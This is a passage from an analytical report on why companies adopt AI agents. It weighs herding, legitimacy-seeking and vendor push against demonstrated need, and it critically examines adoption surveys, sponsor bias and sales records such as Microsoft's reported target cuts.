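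So about one useless agent in six would be adopted by every later company. The model is symmetrical, so the industry would also reject about one useful agent in six. The exact figure depends on the rule for ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, a company whose evidence is tied tosses a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

Copying still helps the company that does it, because it nearly halves the 30% chance of being wrong that the company would face if it relied on its own trial. But it hurts everybody else, because the trial results of later companies never influence anyone. If 100 companies pooled their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Without pooling, 100 purchases are no better evidence than the two that started the cascade, so the hundredth buyer, like the third, can be only 84% sure from the others'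 purchases that the agent works.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that companies see one another's decisions but not how their trials turned out. If trial outcomes were public, companies could pool their evidence, and a long enough run of failures would eventually change the industry's behaviour. Even one published failure can matter, because it reduces the lead of good outcomes over bad from two to one. The next company whose own trial fails then has equal evidence for and against adopting, and declines. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that a little new information can break up the crowd because so little information went into forming it.

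Real companies hear about some results, mostly successes. The model's other assumptions are also doubtful. An agent that handles refunds well may be bad at purchasing, so a rival's success should count for less than the model implies. Two companies that relied on the same vendor's demonstration have not run independent trials, so the crowd may know even less than it appears to. Companies can also choose how many seats to buy, and the size of an order may reveal how confident the buyer is. On this last objection, Chari and Kehoe (2002) found in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds disappear from the basic model when investors can vary how much they invest, but return when investors can also choose when to invest.

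Not all companies have followed others in adopting agents. ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?* cited a Gartner poll in which 31% of respondents planned to wait for the technology to develop before investing further.

### Copying to look well run

A company may also copy others because adoption makes it look competent to its board, investors or customers. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 sociology article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) described three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, and normative pressure comes from professions. Mimetic pressure, which best fits the pump maker, comes from "standard responses to uncertainty", according to the original wording quoted in the forum post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices*.

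Herding and copying for legitimacy can look the same from outside, but they lead to different reactions when an agent fails. A company that adopted an agent because it took other companies' adoption as evidence that the agent works should stop when it learns otherwise, while one that copied for approval can continue as long as its audience still approves. The second company may also announce an agent and hardly use it, since the announcement earns the approval.

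Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested whether companies gain approval this way. They examined reports linking companies to popular management techniques such as teams, employee empowerment and total quality management (TQM), as well as how fully companies had implemented TQM. Companies associated with the techniques did not perform better economically, but people admired them more and thought them more innovative and better managed, and their chief executives were paid more. Admired companies may attract more coverage of their methods, which could explain part of the link. None of the techniques was an AI product, so the study supports the mechanism but does not show that it explains purchases of agents.

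The finding on pay suggests that executives, as well as companies, have a motive to adopt agents. In a model by Scharfstein and Stein, discussed by both Banerjee and Bikhchandani et al., managers copy one another to protect their reputations. A chief executive who buys a useless agent can blame bad luck if every competitor bought one too, but one who is alone in refusing a useful agent doesn't have that excuse.

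Companies may be copying one another for legitimacy when they appoint chief AI officers, since a new title is quick to create and easy for outsiders to see. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives and found that 76% of their organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% in 2025. But a company with many AI projects also has practical reasons to put someone in charge of them, so the increase alone does not show why companies made the appointments.

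The theory of management fashion predicts that a technique's popularity will fade even if nobody discovers anything new about it, whereas in the herding model a cascade lasts until new information arrives. Abrahamson (1996) argued in *Management Fashion* that society expects managers to be both rational and up to date. Consultants, business writers, management gurus and business schools compete to tell them which technique currently meets both expectations. A technique cannot stay at the forefront for long, because there would then seem to be no progress.

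Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve quality. He cites an estimate that 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. According to a later survey, more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. The number of articles about them also rose and fell, and by 1986 it was back to its level before the boom. Abrahamson and Fairchild found in *Management Fashion* that writing about a fashion was emotional and enthusiastic while the fashion rose, and became more reasoned and qualified only as it declined. Managers who rely on that writing therefore get the most careful assessments after they have already adopted the practice.

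Quality circles are an imperfect comparison for agents, because agents keep improving and a company may have good reason to drop one and later buy another. Companies abandoning agents that still worked, or moving on to a new idea without checking whether the old one had helped, would be better evidence of a fashion.

### What executives and engineers report

In a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind led their organisations to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value (IBM, 2025). IBM, which sells AI and consulting, conducted the survey with the research firm Oxford Economics between February and April 2025. The question was not specifically about agents, and "some technologies" could mean one small project. Many chief executives apparently want proof of value but feel unable to wait for it. Only 37% agreed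 that it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", and 65% said they were choosing AI uses by their return on investment.

WRITER (2026), a company that sells an agent platform, reported that 75% of executives considered their company's AI strategy "more for show" than for actual internal guidance. The research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees for WRITER in the United States and several European countries between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. The survey included only executives whose companies allowed generative AI and employees who already used it.

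The 75% figure is about strategies, and a company with an empty strategy may still have agents doing useful work. The executives also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Although 97% said AI had been beneficial, 48% called adoption at their company a massive disappointment and 54% said it was tearing the company apart. WRITER's announcement omits the question wording, and the results suggest that respondents may have agreed with whatever they were shown. The survey is reasonable evidence that some executives see AI strategy as a display, but the 75% is not a reliable estimate of how many do.

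WRITER also has an interest in alarming results. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, a page about the project, includes a client's praise for the firm's ability to "correctly predict and plug into the zeitgeist". That ability is useful in a marketing partner but out of place in a survey.

*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) offers the views of engineers, who are lower in the company hierarchy. The researchers collected 234 conference talks about agents released between September 2024 and September 2025, and kept 138 after screening. A language model extracted the main points from the transcripts, and three other models checked them. The researchers kept only points that at least two of the three confirmed, and two of the researchers then reviewed the results.

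Su and colleagues found five kinds of motive for adopting agents. One was encouragement from senior leaders to rebuild products around them. The others were the prospect of automating work, the falling cost of running models, engineering needs, and better service for customers. Several agent projects had failed because they were a poor fit for the needs of the business. Teams then chose their uses more carefully and sometimes combined generative AI with older machine learning.

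Su and colleagues do not say in their article how many talks mentioned each motive, so we cannot tell from it whether pressure from leaders mattered more than cost. Established conferences had invited the speakers to present their work, so the speakers had reason to emphasise good engineering decisions and little reason to say that a director had wanted an agent. The talks may therefore understate pressure from leaders. But the universities behind the study had no agent platform to sell, unlike IBM and WRITER.

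### Mandates for employees

Chief executives under pressure often respond by giving orders to the rest of the company. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026, and 80% reported an AI transformation mandate from their chief executive. Only 11% thought they were fully ready for the scale at which they expected to deploy agents within a year. The gap between these figures suggests that many executives received the mandate before they had the means to carry it out. The mandate could still have reflected a real need, since a chief executive may have seen a problem that the technology department had ignored.

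Some companies pressure employees to use AI by tying their careers to it. In WRITER's survey, 77% of executives said that employees who refused to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion or leadership roles, and 60% planned to lay off people who could not or would not use it. These are stated intentions, and nobody checked how many companies followed through. Executives may also feel threatened, as 64% of the chief executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their company through the shift to AI.

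Companies mandate AI use because their staff use less of it than the companies have bought. The chief executives in IBM's 2026 survey estimated that only 25% of their workforce used AI regularly, and 83% thought success depended more on people's adoption than on the technology. But staff may use a tool little because they are slow to learn it or because it does not help with their work. Companies that mandate its use assume that staff are slow to learn, and make it harder to detect when the tool does not help.

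Suppose an insurer gives an agent to 200 claims handlers and it saves time for 50 of them. If use is voluntary, roughly those 50 will keep using it, and the insurer can find out what their claims have in common. If promotion depends on weekly use, perhaps 180 will use it, including many who then redo the work by hand. The insurer can then no longer tell where the agent saves time, which is what it most needs to know, much as an industry loses information in a cascade. An outsider would mistake use by 180 handlers for evidence of customer pull.

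WRITER's figures on resistance have a similar problem. WRITER reported that 29% of employees had sabotaged their company's AI strategy, but its examples of sabotage included both refusing to use AI and using unapproved tools. The figure can therefore include both employees who may see no use for the product and employees who want AI, though perhaps not the AI their company bought.

The best argument for a mandate is that some tools become useful only with practice. In WRITER's survey, the heaviest users saved nearly nine hours a week, while the laggards saved two. If the laggards would catch up after a few months of practice, a temporary requirement could help them. But the heaviest users may have jobs that suit AI, in which case forcing their colleagues to practise would achieve little. Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries and warned that most leaders were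 misreading basic measures of access and adoption.

### When it makes sense to adopt without proof

A company that waits for a demonstrated need may wait too long, because agents take time to learn. Su and colleagues describe teams that redesigned their systems repeatedly and discovered gaps in their tools only after early deployments. A latecomer may still be making such mistakes while a rival that made them earlier cuts its prices. Abrahamson did not regard managers who follow fashions as merely gullible, because they do so partly to learn about techniques that might solve real problems.

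A high failure rate is compatible with this argument. Suppose an insurer starts four agent projects at £1 million each, expecting one to succeed but not knowing which. If the successful project is worth £5 million, the insurer gains £1 million overall, even though three fail. In IBM's 2025 survey, chief executives said that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return. Those initiatives could still have been a sensible set of experiments, especially as a project can miss its expected return and still make money.

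The argument supports pilots much more strongly than full deployment. The insurer could try an agent on 5% of its claims and learn most of what it would learn from using it on all of them, and a bad agent would do far less damage. When waiting would do little harm, the insurer may do better still to let its rivals experiment first.

Learning also requires a company to find out whether a project worked. According to *Chief AI Officers solving the ai roi puzzle* (2025), 68% of chief AI officers start AI projects even if they cannot assess the impact. Some benefits are hard to measure, and an officer may reasonably back a promising idea whose value will take years to appear. But a company that routinely starts projects it cannot assess cannot justify them as a way to learn, because it will not know which ones to repeat. The teams in Su and colleagues' study that improved their selection criteria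 could do so only because they recognised that some agents had failed.

### How vendors amplify imitation

Vendors that make adoption visible do not have to persuade every customer directly. *Innovators and imitators*, a paper on how companies choose whom to copy, argues that most firms compare themselves with a broad group of others and adopt an innovation once it is widely accepted, while a minority compare themselves with other innovators. A vendor can therefore use a famous early customer to attract the minority and a long list of ordinary customers to attract the rest. A column in MIT Technology Review described an earlier example, arguing that once Jack Welch's General Electric had publicly committed itself to the internet, imitation "became imperative".

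Customer stories can mislead even when each one is true. Suppose ten companies try a useless agent in the herding model above. On average, three of the trials will make it look useful. If the vendor publishes those three and a buyer treats them as the only trials, the buyer will conclude that the agent is 93% likely to be useful. If the buyer saw all ten results, the figure would be about 3%. A careful buyer will suspect that failures are missing, but cannot correct for them without knowing how many companies tried the product.

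Forecasts add to the pressure to adopt agents. ITPro quoted a 2025 Gartner forecast that agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help within four years, and Microsoft's claim that there would be 1.3 billion agents by 2028. Su and colleagues open their article with Gartner's forecast that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. That forecast counts what software companies put into their products, whether or not customers want it, but a director could easily take it to mean that 40% of competitors are ahead.

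In May 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of companies without a thorough plan for how their people use AI would lose their best AI staff to competitors. The advice to invest in people may well be good, but a manager cannot check the prediction before deciding, and the threat of losing staff to competitors encourages a quick decision. Analysts do not always encourage adoption, however. As described earlier, Gartner has also forecast widespread cancellations and criticised agent washing.

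Vendors' events have a similar effect because they show buyers many other people's projects. Su and colleagues cite a count of 720 sessions on AI agents in a single week at re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference. Someone who attends even ten of them will probably leave thinking that everyone else has started working on agents.

The surveys can increase the pressure they measure. IBM's 2025 announcement reported that fear of falling behind drove premature investment, but it also quoted IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, who wrote that leaders who were not using AI and their own data to move forward were "making a conscious business decision not to compete". Lomanto (2026), WRITER's marketing chief, used the company's results similarly in *Key findings from our 2026 AI adoption survey*, telling other marketing chiefs that the 29% of companies getting significant returns "understand something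 the majority missed".

Vendor push and imitation pressure therefore overlap. A purchase that depends on the seller's one-sided success stories is vendor-driven under the counterfactual definition, even if the buyer wanted to keep up with competitors.

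## How many companies use agents, according to surveys?

Published estimates of the share of companies using agents in 2025 and 2026 range from 15% to 75%, and Gartner (2025) found both figures in one survey. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different things and surveyed different people at companies of different sizes. Most surveys don't include a question about why companies adopted agents, so the reasons would be unclear even if the estimates were accurate.

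### The Census Bureau's count

The largest survey, run by the US Census Bureau, covers AI in general. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, it also asked a longer set of questions about AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses and found that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

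Only about 10% of the businesses that the Census Bureau contacted replied. With 117,000 answers, chance alone would move the 18% by only a fraction of a point, but a large sample doesn't correct for differences between the businesses that replied and those that didn't. If 25% of the businesses that didn't reply used AI, the true rate would be about 24%. The Census Bureau adjusts for nonresponse, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. Such adjustments can correct for restaurants replying less often than law firms, but not for AI users replying more readily than similar firms that don't use AI.

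The firms' own forecasts were accurate, which suggests that they took the question seriously. They expected the rate to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.7% in late June, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the Census figures. By the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, the rate had reached 25.0%.

The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice, and the results show how much wording matters. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". The bureau intended to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, but some respondents thought the question didn't apply to them. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that others answered no even though they used AI for hiring or accounting. Ramp, which sells corporate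 cards and spending software, had long argued that the official rate was too low. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that the rate rose from about 10% to about 18% when the bureau broadened the question to any business function.

The second change came in October 2026, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether this would confuse respondents, but it seems to have had little effect on their answers. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one. The range of activities that counted made a much greater difference.

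### What the Census figures suggest about agents and need

The Census Bureau's regular question doesn't separate agents from other AI. Its earlier wording listed "virtual agents" and voice recognition as examples of AI, and the current wording mentions "virtual SI agents for customer service". A business that uses only a chatbot would answer yes to either version.

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 10.1% of American businesses that used AI, or under 2% of all businesses, said it had replaced a task that an employee used to do. This is a little closer to a measure of agent use, but it isn't a count of agents, because an assistant can replace a task such as translation, and an agent can take on work that nobody did before. Still, it suggests that few firms had handed whole jobs to AI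 last winter.

Most firms that used AI also used it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. In North Carolina, 63% of businesses with AI had not changed their operations to accommodate it, for example by training staff or designing new workflows. A firm can easily use an assistant without changing anything else, but it has to give an agent that pays refunds at least a login and a spending limit.

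The Census Bureau also asked businesses that didn't plan to use AI why they didn't. The NC Department of Commerce (2026) published the answers for North Carolina, where adoption is close to the national average. Of these North Carolina businesses, 63% said AI was "not applicable" to them, 22% cited a lack of knowledge, 22% cited privacy or security, and 13% cited immature technology. Only 7% said AI was too expensive.

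Since 56% of the state's businesses had no plans to use AI, about 36% of all its businesses had ruled it out as not applicable, nearly twice the 19% that were using it. Some that ruled it out may be wrong, because a plumber who has never seen an AI system handle bookings can't judge whether it would help. But few businesses cited cost, which suggests that discounts would win over few of those that ruled AI out. Bundling AI or turning it on by default could still make them users, because neither requires them to see a need first.

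Bonney and colleagues found signs that AI spreads both from the top down and from the bottom up. According to a summary of their paper by the AI company TinyFish, both the firm and its workers used AI in 14.4% of firms. In another 6.8%, workers used it for their tasks although the firm did not count itself as a user, and in 2.5% the firm used it but its workers did not.

The 6.8% and the 2.5% are not reliable measures of customer pull and pressure from above, respectively. The question about workers covered six months and the one about the firm covered two weeks, so a firm whose staff tried a chatbot in September and then stopped would fall into the 6.8%. Workers may also have started with a free product that a vendor had added to their office software. A firm with AI but no workers using it may have automated a process that runs without staff, which could be what it wanted.

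### 18%, 41% and 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau estimated that 18% of firms had adopted AI. In a household survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives found that firms using AI employed 78% of the labour force.

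These figures have different units. If an economy has 99 firms of ten people and one firm of 1,000, and the large firm and nine of the small ones use AI, then adoption is 10% of firms. Those ten firms employ 1,090 of the 1,990 workers, or 55%. If 300 people at the large firm and five at each of the nine small ones use AI themselves, 17% of workers use it. A newspaper could call any of these three correct figures the adoption rate.

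The American economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide 27% of jobs, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs. Allen thinks differences in units and samples are probably the main reason the surveys disagree.

But they can't explain most of the gap between 18% and 78%. Weighting the Census figures by employment raises the rate to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. Giving large firms more weight would not close the rest, because even among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census rate was only about 30% in February 2026, according to Willison. Either the two groups of respondents were counting different things, or one group was wrong.

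Allen suggests several possible reasons for this. The executives chose from a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, and a list can remind people of systems they would otherwise forget. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to report that they use AI. After two years of the narrower question, respondents to the Census survey may still report only substantial use. Some may not know whether their colleagues use AI, and about one in ten answered "do not know".

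Another comparison suggests that the Census Bureau misses a lot of use. Bonney and colleagues report that firms whose workers use AI for tasks account for 41% of employment, and in the household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and almost no one elsewhere did. More likely, many people use AI at work without the knowledge of the person who fills in the Census form.

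Much of the use is also light. In the household survey, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. About nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

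### Surveys about agents

Surveys about agents are much smaller, and most come from firms with something to sell. Gartner, which sells advice, surveyed managers responsible for business software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. KPMG surveys large companies every quarter. *Agentic AI is accelerating. Execution is lagging*, by the research firm IDC, surveyed the heads of business functions such as finance and procurement. Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) comes from ChapsVision, a software company that sells agents.

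| Survey | Date | Who answered | Sponsor's business | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | May–June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders at organisations with 250 or more staff | Research and advice | Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |
| Gartner | May–June 2025 | The same 360 | Research and advice | Piloting, deploying or having deployed some form of agent | 75% |
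| Sinequa | March 2026 | 740 executives at companies with 5,000 or more staff | Agent software | Agents in live production | 51% |
| Sinequa | March 2026 | The same 740 | Agent software | Production systems that met ChapsVision's definition of an agent | 24% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels, worldwide | Consulting | At least scaling agents in one or more functions | 40% at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 22% at smaller ones |
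| KPMG | Third quarter of 2026 | Leaders of large companies, about 130 in an earlier quarter | Audit and consulting | Building, testing or deploying agents | 62% |
| IDC | Undated | 1,967 heads of business functions, worldwide | Research and advice | Agentic initiatives already under way | 56.1% |

Gartner's two figures differ so much because of what counted as an agent. The 15% covers only fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as needing no human oversight. That excludes the shop described earlier, which has a real agent in production but requires an employee to approve large refunds. But the 15% also includes companies that were only considering a fully autonomous agent. The 75% is too broad, because it includes pilots and anything else respondents called an agent. Neither figure measures how many companies had an agent doing real work, and both date from mid-2025, since when models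 have improved greatly.

The reported share of companies using agents depends on which stages of adoption are counted. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of larger organisations were at least scaling agents somewhere, another 17% were piloting them and 16% were experimenting, so the share could accurately be reported as 40%, 57% or 73%. The 40% includes organisations scaling agents in any department, so a bank with an agent resetting passwords in IT counts the same as one with agents in every department. Tinkoff and colleagues found that no more than 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in any one function, with IT the highest and manufacturing the lowest at 3%.

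KPMG describes its 62% figure inconsistently on its results page. In one place, it says 62% of executives report "deployment" of agents. In another, it says 62% of organisations are "building, testing, or deploying" them, which would include a company that has only a prototype. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, used the first description and put "Now Deploying" in the headline. A director who read only that headline would think most large rivals were already using agents.

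The same problem makes it hard to measure growth. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reported that 42% of organisations had "deployed at least some agents" in September 2025. The rise to 62% a year later means little if the later figure also counts companies that are still building agents. The sample was also small, with about 130 respondents in late 2025. If KPMG's latest samples were similar in size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 12 points between two quarters, more than the nine-point rise from 53% to 62% in its latest results.

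ChapsVision tried to check what its respondents meant. It asked executives to place their most advanced system on a scale of six types, from a chatbot to several agents working together. It counted only the top two types as agents, which reduced the share of companies using agents from 51% to 24%. It excluded pilots and systems that followed prescribed steps.

This is useful evidence of agent washing, or at least of confusion, but the 24% isn't reliable either. The same executives supplied both figures, and only 13% of them said they could easily tell an agent from an assistant or chatbot. The report's text and charts also disagree. The share with agents in live production is 51% in the text but 76% in the chart beside it, and the share of respondents who name unreliable output as a barrier is 43% in the text but 78% in the chart. Whoever prepared the charts seems to have pasted in figures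 from an earlier chart.

### Sponsors and samples

A survey's sponsor can benefit from either a high or a low adoption figure. KPMG and McKinsey sell help with adopting agents and have business ties to OpenAI, so they benefit from a high rate, which can make clients think they are behind. ChapsVision benefits from a low rate because it argues that most companies have bought only chatbots and need better ways to connect AI to their own data, and it sells software for doing that. IDC's customers include vendors, and its page offers an interactive tool for finding "the use cases most relevant to your customers", which turns buyers' answers into sales material.

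These surveys differ in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of the sponsor. The choice of respondents may matter more. ChapsVision accepted only people directly involved with AI, who are more likely than others to work at companies with AI projects. McKinsey surveyed people in 97 countries and weighted the answers by each country's share of world output, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026). But 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which are a tiny fraction of all companies.

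The Census figures provide a rough check on KPMG's 62%, because any company that uses agents is using AI. Willison calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in any form, averaged over the six surveys up to early October 2026. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% last winter among very large firms in the sectors where AI use was most common. KPMG's figure is higher than either, though it covers agents alone. KPMG's companies are bigger than most of those with 250 employees, adoption has grown since the winter, and the Census Bureau probably misses some use. Even so, it is hard to believe that 62% of large companies have agents in production.

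A reasonable guess is that between a quarter and two-fifths of large companies had an agent doing real work by mid-2026, usually in one or two departments. Among American firms of all sizes, the share is probably below 10%, since only a quarter report using any AI and most of that use is light. Both guesses could be wrong by a lot, and the second assumes the Census Bureau did not miss most of the agents.

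Growth was also concentrated among larger organisations. In McKinsey's survey, the share rose from 27% to 40% in a year among larger organisations and stayed at about 22% among smaller ones. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use of AI rose between December and May only among firms with at least 20 employees. Customer pull could explain this, because a large company has more repetitive work and can spread the cost of setting up an agent over more of it. Vendor push could explain it equally well, because vendors' salespeople and engineers visit the customers with the largest budgets.

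### What a "yes" says about need

The furniture retailer, the accountancy practice and the pump maker in the earlier invented examples would give the same answers to these surveys, although only the retailer had a demonstrated need. All three would tell KPMG that they were deploying agents and tell the Census Bureau that they used AI, provided that someone at the accountancy practice knew its software bundle included an agent.

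In Gartner's survey, 75% of respondents were at least piloting some form of agent, but only 14% strongly agreed that IT, business users and leadership were aligned on what problems AI would solve. The rest may still have had problems to solve, since a finance department can know exactly what it wants while the IT department disagrees. But many companies were evidently trying agents before they had agreed on what to use them for.

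Gartner also found that organisations without a shared view of the problems were nearly twice as likely to expect agents to have the most impact on office productivity. Those with a clearer view tended to choose specific work such as customer service or sales. Vendors can most easily bundle agents with office software, so companies without a plan may take whatever agents are included. The survey can't confirm this because Gartner asked where agents would matter, not how companies had got them.

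McKinsey's results include a sign of customer pull. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. Those organisations had a job to do and compared at least two ways of doing it, which comes close to demonstrating a need. But the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%, even though more large organisations were scaling agents. The question covered all AI, and benefits may take longer than a year to reach the accounts, but if agents clearly meet a need, the benefits should eventually appear there.

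In the surveys of motives discussed earlier, executives usually explain why they invest in AI in general, not why they made a particular purchase. An executive can sincerely say that the company chooses projects by their return without knowing who first proposed an agent for the claims department.

### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would start from a particular agent. An interviewer could ask each company to pick the agent that did the most work last month, or choose one at random from a list, and then ask:

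- What can it change without a person's approval, and how many tasks did it complete last week?
- Who first proposed it, and had a vendor or consultant already contacted the company about agents?
- What problem was it meant to solve, and did anybody write down the size of the problem before the purchase?
- Did the company compare it with other options, such as more staff or a script?
- Did the company pay a separate price for it, and would it have bought it that year without the discount, bundle or default?
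- Did the agent perform as the seller had promised?

The first question would let researchers record what the system does instead of arguing over the word "agent". The others match the definition of vendor-driven adoption and the three parts of a demonstrated need. If surveys also asked about tests before launch, researchers could compare testing at companies that sought out an agent with testing at companies that were sold one.

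Such a survey would produce a range, not a single figure. Suppose it covers 100 agents. For 30 of them, the buyer has a record of the problem that predates any sales contact, paid full price and got what the seller had promised. Another 25 came in a bundle or by default, and their owners say they would not have paid for them separately. The other 45 have mixed or missing answers. The vendor-driven share would then be between 25% and 70%. That range is wide, but existing surveys can't rule out any figure from zero to 100%.

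The question about what the company would have done is the weakest, because people are bad at answering hypothetical questions and a manager may not want to admit to an impulsive purchase. Researchers could check some of the answers by returning to the same companies after a discount ends. They could also ask for the document that described the problem, and interview someone who works with the agent as well as the buyer. To measure the effect of wording, they could randomly split the sample in half and give each half a different definition of an agent.

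The main expense would be sampling, but the Census Bureau already has a suitable list of companies and surveys each business several times a year, so it could add two or three of these questions more cheaply than anyone else. It would need to sample large firms at a higher rate than small ones, because most firms have fewer than five employees.

### Measuring adoption from production records

Companies could also learn about adoption from records their software already keeps. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, proposes using logs of sessions, requests and completed tasks to measure how far a group of workers has changed its habits. Ordinary usage dashboards don't measure this. Microsoft's dashboard counts a person as an active Copilot user after one deliberate action in 28 days, so someone who tried it once is counted the same as someone who relies on it.

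People who use AI at work can still use it very little. Young cites figures from ActivTrak, which monitors office work, in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In another ActivTrak analysis, 82% of users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work.

Young divides adoption into five stages called Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed, and gives each a threshold that a computer can check against the logs. The method applies only to groups such as teams, because scoring individuals would amount to surveillance and make people less willing to use the tools honestly. So far, Young has tested it only on invented data, and it distinguished a healthy group from five kinds of failure. The test shows that a program can calculate the stages, but Young acknowledges that it doesn't show whether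 the thresholds match what happens in real companies.

The approach also assumes that AI projects fail mainly for organisational reasons, and it links each kind of stalled adoption to a remedy. A company that relied on it could easily overlook the possibility that staff had tried the agent and found they didn't need it. Mandates would also distort the logs, as in the earlier example of the insurer that tied promotion to weekly use.

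Agents can also work without anybody asking them to, so counting their actions doesn't show whether people use their work. An agent that sorts every incoming email will record thousands of actions a day even if nobody opens the folders it creates. A useful record would have to track results. For a refund agent, it would include how many payments went through without a correction, how often staff took over a case, and how long customers waited.

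Many companies already have records of how work went before they adopted an agent. For example, a shop's ticketing system holds the date, duration and outcome of every earlier refund request, so the shop can reconstruct a baseline even if nobody measured one. If waiting times had been rising for months before the shop bought the agent and fell afterwards, the shop probably had a real problem that the agent helped to solve. If refunds were already quick and cheap, it would be hard to argue that the shop needed an agent, even if it now uses one often.

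However, logs don't show who proposed the purchase or whether a script would have worked as well. To find out, researchers would have to match the logs with contracts, emails and interviews, and companies rarely give outsiders access to any of these.

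## What do sales, contracts and usage records show?

Sales and usage records are better evidence of demand than surveys, because a company that pays for an agent gives up money it could have spent on something else, while answering a survey is free. But vendors hold most of the records, choose which ones to publish, and sometimes change what they include in a figure.

### From announced deals to renewals

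Some records reveal much more about a customer's need than others. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Record | What it establishes | What could produce it without a need |
|---|---|---|
| Announced deal | A customer signed an agreement | A free trial, or a line in a larger contract |
| Paid seats | The customer paid for access | A bundle, a discount, or seats nobody uses |
| Use | The agent did some work | A default, a mandate, or an automatic trigger |
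| Usage-based billing that the customer switched on | The customer chose to pay for the agent's work | Spending that nobody checks against results |
| Repeat purchase | The customer wanted more after trying it | A discount on the larger order, or pressure from the board |
| Renewal at full price | The customer kept paying without a discount | Automatic renewal, or the cost of switching |
| Renewal at full price after measured results | The customer had evidence that the agent worked and still paid | Very little, though a cheaper alternative might exist |

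The ranking is only a rough guide. A firm that buys 20 seats and uses them all every day probably needs them more than a firm whose contract for 2,000 seats renews automatically.

Suppose a vendor announces 100 deals. Fifty of the customers pay, 30 put an agent into production, 20 renew at full price, and eight of those 20 had measured what the agent achieved. The vendor can truthfully advertise 100 customers, although only eight have provided strong evidence that they need the agent. The others may need it too, but an outsider can't tell. Evidence from renewals also arrives late, since a customer that signed a three-year contract in early 2025 doesn't come up for renewal until 2028.

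### Microsoft's sales targets

In December 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that several Microsoft divisions had lowered their sales growth targets for certain AI products after many salespeople missed their targets in the financial year that ended in June 2025. The report relied on two salespeople in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, who said that Microsoft rarely lowers quotas for specific products.

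Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building agents. In one American sales unit, fewer than a fifth of salespeople had met a target of increasing Foundry sales by 50%, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pushes back on report claiming it cut AI sales targets*. Microsoft reportedly cut another unit's target from doubling Foundry sales to increasing them by 50%.

A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft denies reports of lower AI sales targets* disputed the report, saying that "aggregate sales quotas for AI products have not been lowered" and that The Information had confused growth with quotas. But the company did not deny reducing growth targets, and it had not replied to TechRadar's request for clarification.

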